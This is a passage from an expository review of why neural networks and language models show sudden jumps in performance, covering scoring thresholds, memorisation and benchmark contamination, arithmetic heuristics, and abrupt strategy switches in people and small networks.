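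This kind of fading is fastest at the beginning and slows down as less remains, with no sudden change. But Xu and colleagues plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, as is usual for grokking, which makes the same curve look like a plateau followed by a drop.

The jump in modular addition is harder to explain by how performance is scored. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the held-out loss stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs and then dropped sharply, whereas in the linear model it falls from the first step. The threshold can account for a jump in accuracy if the held-out loss improves steadily during the plateau, but if the loss is flat too, changing the score from accuracy to loss does not remove the jump. Xu and colleagues also cite experiments by Yunis and colleagues (2024) in which the held-out loss dropped suddenly just as the network's weight matrices began to approach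 low rank, where a few patterns are enough to describe them.

In modular addition, the restricted and excluded losses change gradually during the plateau. But they track the rotation circuit inside the network rather than simply scoring its answers more fairly.

### Exact-match scoring and emergent abilities

The argument about scoring has most influenced the debate over language models. Wei and colleagues stress that one can't predict emergent abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

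The best-known reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that the probability $p$ of getting a single token right rises smoothly with the size of the model. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model gets an answer of $n$ tokens completely right with probability $p^n$. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

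| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A 30-point rise in accuracy per token between the first two rows raises the score by only 11 points, while a 9-point rise between the last two rows raises it by 55. The number of wrong tokens, shown in the last column, falls in proportion to the rise in accuracy per token, so a researcher who counts wrong tokens sees no jump.

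A small test makes the plateau look flatter. About nine times out of ten, a model with a true score of 0.1% will get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, and the graph will then show it at zero. Having few large models to test also makes the rise look more sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the assumption of independent errors is false, but they find that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

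The three-digit addition scores fit this account quite well. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The share of correct digits rises by about 19 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and about 13 between the last two, so by this measure the improvement doesn't accelerate. But three models are too few to show how accuracy changes between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

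Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped with model size when they scored by accuracy, but performance improved gradually when they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. They also generated more test questions, and even the smallest models scored above chance on the larger test.

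Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too, because a model gets the point only when it gives the right option the highest probability. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this scoring with the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. This would be weaker evidence that scoring causes the jumps if most of the tasks used one of those two methods anyway. Chance could also have produced some of the jumps, because about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of models give almost 90,000 combinations in which to look for one.

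The team also created an emergent ability on purpose. They trained a series of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its squared error was below a cutoff, which works like the threshold in the linear model. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images appeared suddenly at a certain network size.

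Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. They warned that scoring by exact match can hide gradual improvement, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. They considered the explanation incomplete, partly because performance also jumps on many classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold. But Wei and colleagues also observed that scoring only the final answer doesn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

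Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, than in the paper. In the article, he said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper says that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of measure

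Berti and colleagues dispute how smooth the new curves are. They see irregularities in the graphs that use edit distance. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the graphs based on more test questions, because it makes a large jump, from under 10% to nearly 100%, look small. They also question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

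Whether the last objection holds depends on what the measure is for. An answer of 2724, with three of its four digits correct, is useless to someone who needs the sum, so for that person the jump in exact-match accuracy is real and important. The three correct digits are still useful to someone who wants to know whether the model was improving before the jump.

Berti and colleagues also list tasks on which performance jumps even when answers can earn partial credit, including French-to-English translation. The translation example is less convincing because it was scored with BLEU, which compares sequences of up to four words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU also has abrupt steps. A three-word translation identical to the reference gets zero, because it contains no sequence of four words.

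Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

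To test the mirage explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. Results on RACE, a reading comprehension test, also count against scoring as the sole explanation. RACE uses the same multiple-choice grading as MMLU and similar prompts, but performance on it rose from the beginning. The researchers suspect that MMLU shows a plateau because it is harder.

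The result is narrower than some summaries suggest. After the turning point the scores climb gradually, so the curve bends rather than jumps. Physicists use a stricter test for a transition, checking whether it gets sharper in larger systems. The value 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Pre-training loss is also not always a reliable guide to ability. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do when the data changed.

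### What a smooth measure can hide

Du and colleagues found that the Brier score was already improving before the turning point, while accuracy was flat. This fits the mirage explanation, in which a continuous measure shows progress that accuracy misses. But the Brier score can also improve because a model becomes less confident, even if it knows no more than before.

Take a question with four options. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and puts all its confidence in a random option gets 0 when it happens to be right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 1.5. If it puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others, the average falls to 1.02. If it gives every option 25%, the score is

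$$0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

A model's score can fall from 1.5 to 0.75 while its answers remain no better than guesses. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it has learned something about the answers. Du and colleagues found that the models' scores were no better than 0.75 until the pre-training loss reached the turning point. A curve that slopes gently from 1.5 to 0.5 can therefore hide the point at which a model that has already become less confident in its guesses starts to learn some of the answers.

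Averages can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose a model learns a thousand small skills, each abruptly but at different times. The average loss then falls in a thousand tiny steps and looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this kind, in which language consists of many separate subtasks and larger networks have the capacity to learn more of them. A model would fail a task that needs several of these skills until it had learned the last one. Schaeffer and colleagues call the hypothesis very interesting and think it merits more study.

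Neither a smooth curve nor a jump proves that the underlying change has the same shape, because every measure, including the loss, is a function of the model's outputs. It helps to use a measure with a known value for guessing, such as the Brier score, which is 0.75 when a model gives equal probability to each of four options. It also helps to look at individual questions and training runs before averaging them.

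### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training runs turned out either good or bad depending on the random seed. This split would be a scoring effect if the two groups merged under a continuous measure, but according to Berti and colleagues, they do not. Zhao and colleagues took language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of their final layers and trained them further with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. When the questions made up 10% or 20% of the mixture, the runs still formed separate groups when measured by the loss. In some cases, a group of weak runs was visible in the loss but not in the accuracy.

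The average over many seeds is misleading here too. As size increased, the odds of success and the average accuracy of successful runs both rose smoothly, but the typical run changed abruptly from failure to success.

Other recent evidence points towards gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp rise with model size. Some curves were wave-shaped, and on three of the harder benchmarks performance declined among the largest models. These results do not rule out jumps within a single family of models. Families can jump at different sizes, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did, so pooling thousands of models with different training data would make many such jumps look like a gradual rise.

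Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), as reported by Berti and colleagues, argue that a benchmark curve cannot show that an ability is emergent, whether the curve is smooth or abrupt. They say researchers would instead have to find an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour in simpler terms than the individual weights do. The rotation circuit in modular addition comes close to meeting this standard. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and find that nobody has yet applied it to most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue.

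Gu and colleagues (2025) provide some of the clearest evidence against a pure scoring explanation, again according to Berti and colleagues. They mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text and measured how much of the biographies language models learned. As they increased either the size of the model or the share of biographies in the mixture, learning began abruptly at a certain point. The transition was visible in the loss on validation data, which is a continuous measure, so a pass mark had not created it. Below the critical share, the models retained almost nothing, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times in training. But the sudden improvement was in memorisation, because facts such as an invented person's birthday follow from no rule.

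## The view that memorisation accounts for the jump

Gu and colleagues' experiment shows that memorisation alone can produce a sudden improvement. One possible cause is that the training data contain the test questions, or examples so similar that a memorised answer fits. A network may also need a mechanism for retrieving what it has memorised, in which case its score stays flat until that mechanism forms.

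### Test questions in the training data

Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share $\ell$ of a test and would get a share $a$ of the remaining questions right by other means. Its score is then

$$\ell + (1-\ell)\,a.$$

A model that would score 20% on unfamiliar questions gets 60% if it has memorised half the answers. This can look like a jump on a graph of successive releases, because a test published after one model was trained may be in the next model's training data.

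SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, is vulnerable to memorisation. Its 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before programmers addressed it, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The programmers' original fixes are also public, so a model could have seen them in training.

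OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a search for leaked problems. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, over 15 turns with varying prompts. For certain problems, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini did so for one problem given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the fixes and could have revealed them while questioning, so a second model checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases.

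Memory helps most when the hidden tests require something that isn't in the problem description. One problem requires a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added to the software around version 4.1, and the model solved the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points on the test. That is slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). However, OpenAI traces only the `edit_only` case to memory in any detail.

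OpenAI concludes that gains on the test increasingly reflect exposure to its problems during training. Its examples prove that some exposure occurred, but it doesn't report the share of leaked problems, $\ell$. Scores were also rising slowly at the time, so there was no jump to explain. OpenAI also found that 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. If an uncontaminated model can't solve any of those 82, it can score at most about 84%, and a much higher score would suggest leakage.

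OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, partly because the same search found fewer and milder leaks there. The best models' score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, much faster than on the test with more leakage. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because about 30% of the tasks turned out to be broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks accept incomplete fixes, and memory may have helped with others, but this second audit checked the tasks' quality and didn't measure leakage.

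### What a lookup table can score

In modular addition, the researcher chooses the training data and can calculate what accuracy memorisation could reach on held-out sums. Because $a+b = b+a$, swapping the numbers in a held-out pair gives the same answer. If the researcher trains on a random share $f$ of the ordered pairs, the swapped pair is in the training set with probability $f$. A lookup table that also checks swapped pairs therefore gets about $f$ of the held-out pairs right.

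In the main run by Nanda and colleagues, with modulus 113 and $f = 0.3$, a lookup table that can swap the two inputs would score about 30%, even if it guesses whenever it has no answer. The network reached nearly 100%, so lookup with swapping can't explain its score. Swapping wouldn't help in the division run from *Grokking*, because 3 divided by 2 is 50 modulo 97, while 2 divided by 3 is 33.

One could give the table more ways to reuse its entries. Raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so an entry for 21 + 49 also answers 20 + 50. If $k$ related sums would each supply the answer, the table finds at least one of them with probability of about $1-(1-f)^k$. For $f = 0.3$ this gives:

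| Related sums that can answer 20 + 50 | $k$ | Held-out pairs answered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 20 | 1 | 30% |
| Also 21 + 49 and 19 + 51, in either order | 5 | 83% |
| Also 22 + 48 and 18 + 52, in either order | 9 | 96% |

The lookup table in the last row scores close to the network, but it does more than store answers. Its rule about raising one number and lowering the other is part of the structure of addition, and applying that rule enough times leads from any held-out sum to a stored one. The 30% baseline rules out a table that uses only swapping, but it doesn't show how much more of the structure a network has learned. Researchers can make the test stricter by keeping both orders of each pair on the same side of the split, so swapping no longer helps.

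### Similar examples and uneven samples

Outside arithmetic, near copies are harder to count because similarity comes in degrees. *Grokking Explained* (Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2025) controlled similarity by using artificial data. Each class consisted of several clouds of points, or subclasses, and the network had to say which class a point belonged to. The researchers included fewer points from some subclasses in the training data but kept the test data balanced. This creates a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training and test data.

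One dataset had four classes, each with two subclasses, and all the subclasses were equally far apart. When the researchers removed subclasses entirely from training, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. When they restored them to 20% of their usual share, keeping the total number of examples the same, accuracy rose late, as in grokking. With 4,000 or 5,000 training examples, the late rise appeared even when these subclasses had 1% or 5% of their usual share. A few examples were enough to locate a subclass, but they had little influence on training until the network had fitted the other examples.

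In the other dataset, each class had ten closely spaced subclasses. A late rise occurred even when some subclasses were missing from training. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to information leaking between neighbouring subclasses. A network can correctly classify a point from a missing subclass because the point lies near others of the same class, which is a continuous version of the near copies in modular addition. In some of these runs, accuracy was already very high before the late rise, so the rise was small.

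Carvalho and colleagues conclude that grokking results mainly from distribution shift. Their experiments show that uneven sampling can delay generalisation in both simple networks and two-layer transformers. But they also multiplied the networks' starting weights by eight, a setting taken from earlier work on grokking, so the shift was not the only factor. In the division experiment, they split the table at random and did not deliberately thin out any subclass. To cover that case, they argue that a small sample is itself a shift, because by chance it represents some parts of the data poorly. By that definition, almost every training set is shifted to some degree, so the explanation loses much of its content.

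### A recall mechanism that forms late

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how networks learn arbitrary facts during a single training run. They invented people with unique names and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of residence, none of which could be inferred from the others. The main network, a transformer with eight layers and 44 million weights (not counting those that represent the tokens), read short biographies that expressed these facts in varying sentences. For each person, the researchers held back some sentence patterns for testing, so the network had to recall facts it had seen when prompted with wording that was new for that person.

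The loss on these facts went through three phases. The network first learned how common each answer was overall. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, predictions based only on these frequencies would have a loss of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The loss then stayed for a long time at the level the network could reach without learning anything about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Finally, the network began to learn who was born where.

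During the plateau, the network was building the circuit it needed for recall. To predict a birthplace, a transformer's attention, which selects the earlier tokens to draw on, has to pick out the person's name. Until it does, errors in the predicted birthplace do little to change what the network stores about that name. The researchers tested this by saving one network's attention patterns at different stages and imposing them on a second network as it trained from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the second network had no plateau. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because attention at that stage focused on the words that indicate the type of fact.

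This is strong evidence that a plateau can end without the network discovering a rule that generates the answers, since these answers had no such rule. The network did learn the general fact that the details depend on the name, and it learned how to retrieve them. But this gave it no information about people it had never read about, and it began to give confident wrong answers about them as soon as it began to recall facts. A test with new people would have exposed this limit, but the test with new sentences did not. The rise after the plateau was also gradual, as the network learned one association after another.

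A score can rise even faster when a model has already stored the facts and only lacks a way to retrieve them. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had language models memorise invented facts with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 epochs on 100 facts per relation, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36% of ordinary-language test questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 76% after a single epoch of training on 50 of the facts for each relation, using one ordinary wording, such as a question about who someone's mother is. The model could then retrieve facts outside those 50, respond to other wordings, and answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

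More thorough memorisation made this step work better. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings after the second stage was 35% if the model had memorised for 3 epochs, 89% after 6 and 98% after 20. In one test, a single fact with a single wording was enough to bring accuracy to about 75% after eight epochs. Rote learning thus helped the model gain a more general ability. But the model had memorised all the facts in the first stage, including those held out of the second, and long before the experiment it had learned from ordinary text what a mother is. It learned to connect the memorised facts to this earlier knowledge, and it didn't work out any fact it had not been given.

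### Wrong answers as a tracer

Researchers can separate memory from calculation by putting wrong answers into the training data. A network that reproduces a random wrong answer must have stored it, because no rule of arithmetic produces it. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on half the table for addition modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the answers with random ones. Power and colleagues had found that networks could tolerate some corruption, but here about 1,650 of roughly 4,700 equations were corrupted.

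Without weight decay or similar measures, the network scored close to 100% on both the training data, including its wrong answers, and the held-out sums. A lookup table that swaps operands would score about 33% on the held-out sums, because it would contain the swapped pair half the time and the stored answer would be right in about 65% of those cases.

Doshi and colleagues then asked which neurons did what. Networks that add by rotation have weights that rise and fall in waves, so the researchers measured how close each neuron's weights came to a single wave. If $\tilde{u}_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in a set of weights, their measure is

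$$\frac{\sum_k |\tilde{u}_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\tilde{u}_k|^2\right)^2},$$

which is 1 when all the strength is in one frequency and 1/97 when it is spread evenly over 97. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low values. When the researchers removed neurons from the low end, the network lost the wrong answers but continued to add correctly. When they removed neurons from the high end, held-out accuracy fell, while the network still reproduced the wrong answers. Memory and rule were both present, in largely separate parts of the network.

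With enough weight decay, the network gave the true sums even for equations whose training answers were wrong. Its accuracy on the training data first reached 100%, then dropped suddenly to about 65%, the share of training answers that were correct, while held-out accuracy stayed high. The drop happened when the network discarded memorised answers, much like the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues found. With too little data or too many wrong answers, the network memorised everything and its held-out accuracy stayed at chance.

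A late rise in accuracy can come from memorisation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 ordinary additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct sum for almost all the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those sums as answers. It started to give the wrong answers it had been trained on only after step 5,000, and it eventually reproduced nearly all of them. This late rise in accuracy, measured against the wrong answers, could only be memorisation. It came after generalisation, whereas in grokking memorisation comes first.

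Even then the network continued to calculate. For corrupted examples, the researchers could read the first digit of the true sum from the third of the four layers about half the time, compared with about 10% for the stored wrong digit. By the final layer, the stored digit had almost completely replaced the true one. In a second task, where networks had to chain two facts about people, the researchers erased the person linking the two facts from the network's internal state. This also weakened its recall of memorised wrong answers, which it could in principle have produced without that person. Memorisation in these networks used the same intermediate steps as reasoning, so removing one without damaging the other may be harder than it was in modular addition.

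### Partial rules that add up to arithmetic

Partial rules fall between a list of answers and a complete method, and each one narrows the answer down. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found such rules in four language models that had learned arithmetic from general text. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. If other neurons favoured answers ending in 8, and others favoured answers below 165, only 158 would get support from all of them. The researchers call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

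About 200 neurons in each of Llama3-8B's 16 later layers were enough for most of its accuracy on a given arithmetic operation, and 91% of them matched a pattern that the researchers could name, such as a range of results or an even first number. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. Switching off several types that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much further. This makes it unlikely that the model stores a plain list of answers. There are over 500,000 additions of non-negative whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, and these 3,200 neurons respond to broad patterns among them.

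The rules don't cover every case equally well. On average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A complete algorithm for addition or subtraction, carried out exactly, would have no such gaps. Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training and found that its partial rules developed gradually, with no sudden replacement of an earlier method. But their analysis starts at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first version they examined that was good at arithmetic, so it can't show whether the ability first appeared abruptly.

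In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came to a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and about Llama3.1-8B. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle for 10 represents the last digit, and the circle for 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. According to the researchers, the models combine the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum, as in the clock algorithm.

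To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its internal representation of the first number with the one from another sum. This raised the logit of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting a helix fitted to that representation instead raised it by 7.21, so the helix preserved most of what the model uses. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, and they say the clock may be one of several methods the models use.

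The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to one position on the circle for 10, and a neuron that favours a range of answers could be reading the line or the circle for 100. The remaining disagreement is whether these neurons carry out one method together or are a loose collection of rules. Accuracy doesn't settle this, because GPT-J's score of 80.5% on two-digit sums could come from a clock with noisy readings or from rules with gaps.

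*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a reason to expect different answers for different models. It reports that when models learn addition from scratch, how the text is split into tokens determines whether wave-like representations of numbers appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representations depend on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

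## The view that the jump is a change of strategy

On this view, the jump happens when a learner replaces one strategy for solving a task with another. The network that switched from stored sums to adding by rotation is an example, and its new strategy was closer to the structure of the task. In other cases, the learner switches from working out answers to recalling them, which is further from that structure but can be faster or more reliable.

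### Learning curves of people and animals

According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of the field, early researchers on animal learning disagreed about whether animals improve by trial and error or test hypotheses until one works. Later research often averaged results across animals, which makes the question hard to answer. Suppose ten rats each go from 10% to 90% correct overnight, one rat per night. Their average climbs by 8 points a day, although no rat improves gradually.

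In standard conditioning experiments, the learning curves of individual pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice often rise in a step, while the group average rises smoothly. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* describes the same pattern in navigation. Each mouse improved fairly quickly at finding water, but the mice improved at different times, and at least half of them abruptly changed how they got to it.

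Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to the responses of individual rats and found that responding often started late and then increased relatively gradually, rather than in a step. A model in which learning grows smoothly, and the rat responds only once learning passes a threshold, fitted equally well. In that model the threshold would explain the delay, as it does in the linear model that groks, and the rat need not have changed its strategy.

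The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a study by Donner and Hardy of about 25,000 people who used an online training site, each for more than 500 trials. One of the tasks was to list words that begin with a given three-letter stem. The average performance curves were smooth, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of individuals, depending on the task. The other individuals' curves had one or more breaks. A break could mean that somebody found a new method, but the curve alone doesn't show whether they did.

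Experiments on mental arithmetic come closer, because people reported their method. They practised problems such as 45 × 27, and before each attempt they had 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it. Averaged over everybody, solution times followed a single smooth curve almost perfectly. For individuals, separate curves for the two methods fitted better in all 46 comparisons. Each curve had the form

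$$T = B N^{-\alpha},$$

where $T$ is the solution time, $N$ is the number of times the person has used that method on the problem, $B$ is the time on the first attempt and $\alpha$ sets how fast the time falls. The two methods had similar values of $\alpha$, but recall was much faster from the start. Improvement was smooth within each method, and a change of method added a separate drop in time.

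In these experiments people moved from calculation to recall. Remembering that 45 × 27 is 1,215 makes that problem quicker to answer but helps little with 83 × 16. Young children who practise addition often begin by counting up from one and later count up from the larger number, which works because the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. Both changes save time, but only the children's new method relies on a rule that holds for every sum.

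### The motion and colour task

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, compared people and networks on a task in which an easier strategy becomes available, unannounced, halfway through. People saw a cloud of 200 moving dots, either orange or purple, and pressed one of two keys. The right key depended on which diagonal the dots moved along, and people had to learn this from feedback. After an introduction with easier trials, between 5% and 45% of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random.

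For the first 400 trials, colour was random. After that, orange always went with one key and purple with the other, while the motion rule still applied. On the two hardest levels of motion, people had been right only 60% and 63% of the time, with no improvement across blocks of trials. A large later rise in accuracy on these trials therefore suggests that people had started using colour. In a further experiment, the hardest trials had completely random motion and no feedback, and many people still switched to using colour.

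To decide who had switched suddenly, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials:

$$y(t) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-m(t-t_s)}},$$

where $t_s$ is the midpoint of the rise and $m$ controls its steepness. At the midpoint, accuracy climbs at a rate of $m(y_{\max}-y_{\min})/4$. They calculated the same rate for 20 people in a control group, for whom colour never became useful, and counted a person as a switcher only if the rate was higher than anyone's in the control group.

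By this standard, 49 of 99 people switched, after the researchers had excluded 96 others who hadn't learned the motion rule well. On average, they switched 130 trials after colour became useful, but some switched almost at once and others after about 300 trials. In a questionnaire, 57 of the 99 reported using colour, including 39 of the 49 switchers. So 18 people reported using colour but had no jump that met the standard, and 10 had such a jump but didn't report using colour.

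### How a gradual learner switches suddenly

The networks were about as simple as a network can be. Each had one input for motion, $x_m$, and one for colour, $x_c$. It multiplied each input by two adjustable numbers, a weight $w$ and a gate $g$, and added the two results and some random noise to get its output:

$$\text{output} = x_m w_m g_m + x_c w_c g_c + \text{noise}.$$

The sign of the network's output determined which of two keys counted as its response. Training applied L1 regularisation, a penalty on absolute size, to the gates but not the weights, and added noise to every update. Löwe and colleagues adjusted the motion input so that each network matched one person's accuracy before colour became useful.

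By the same standard, 46 of the 99 networks switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials. Networks that switched were no more likely than chance to be matched to people who switched, so how well each pair had handled motion didn't explain which networks switched. The researchers kept the learning rule and learning rate the same throughout training.

The explanation lies in the two multipliers. While colour is random, it doesn't help the network, and the penalty holds the colour gate near zero. The colour weight carries no penalty, so noise can move it a long way without any effect on the answers. Once colour becomes useful, training pushes the gate open, and the penalty pushes it shut. If one leaves out the noise in the updates, the equations show that the gate opens further only when

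$$x_c\, w_c \times \text{error} > \lambda,$$

where the error is how far the output falls short of the correct value of 1, and $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, is 0.07. The colour input is about 0.22. The networks that later switched had an average colour weight of 1.2 at the moment colour became useful, so their gates could open on any trial with an error above about 0.27. The others had an average weight of 0.4 and needed an error of about 0.80. As the gate opens, the weight also grows faster, which opens the gate faster still. This feedback turns a gradual learning rule into a sudden change in behaviour.

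Löwe and colleagues call the content of the colour weights "silent knowledge". At the start of the colour phase, those weights were more like a lucky starting position than knowledge, because colour had been random until then and the network could not have learned anything useful about it. The phrase fits better once the networks that would later switch began to learn about colour, which they did within a few trials and well before their answers changed.

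Several experiments support this account. When new networks were given the starting weights typical of switchers, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. Without noise in the updates, no network switched suddenly, and with enough noise all did. Noise in the colour weights and gates was enough to produce sudden switches, while noise in the motion weights and gates had almost no effect. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. A larger network with 48 hidden units also switched suddenly, though in only 18 of 99 runs.

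Networks with no penalty, or with a penalty on the squares of the gates, all began to use colour sooner and performed better overall. The long plateau was therefore largely a side effect of the original penalty, which suppressed an input that had become useful. The networks did not need the plateau to prepare for the change.

### A better strategy without a deeper grasp

Colour is easy to see on every trial, and in the second half of the experiment it always indicates the correct answer. Someone who uses it can answer nearly every trial correctly, including those where people using motion were right 60% of the time. But using colour doesn't improve anyone's understanding of how motion determines the answer, which was the only rule for the first 400 trials. If the researchers had made colour random again, the accuracy of people who relied on it alone would have dropped to 50%, while people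 who had never noticed it would have performed as before.

The networks that switched had also partly closed their motion gates, which averaged 0.2 by the end, compared with 0.5 in the networks that didn't switch. If the colours were random, the networks that jumped would probably do worse than those that didn't.

In the second half, the colour rule is as real as the motion rule, so a learner that finds it has arguably discovered something true about the task. I accept this for the trials in the experiment, but whether the colour rule counts as the task's structure depends on which trials the learner is supposed to handle, and the jump looks the same either way. Shortcut rules on the ARC benchmarks raise the same difficulty.

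### Learning from the prompt and recalling from the weights

A language model can answer from examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or from what training has stored in its weights (in-weights learning). In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built an artificial task that a network can solve either way. Each input contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from a matching example. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

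The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test learning from the prompt, they relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each input, which made stored labels useless. To test recall, they left the ninth character out of the examples. In 12-layer transformers, accuracy on the prompt test rose above chance, peaked and then faded as training continued, while accuracy on the recall test rose slowly. Earlier work with the same settings had missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

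The training loss fell throughout, so it could not be seen from that curve alone that the network had gained an ability and then lost it. The lost ability was the more general one, since a network that copies from the prompt can label a character it has never seen. Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to preserve the ability for as long as they trained, which suggests that the prompt strategy needed smaller weights than recall did. Deeper networks lost the ability too. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that the many rare words in ordinary text may delay the decline there.

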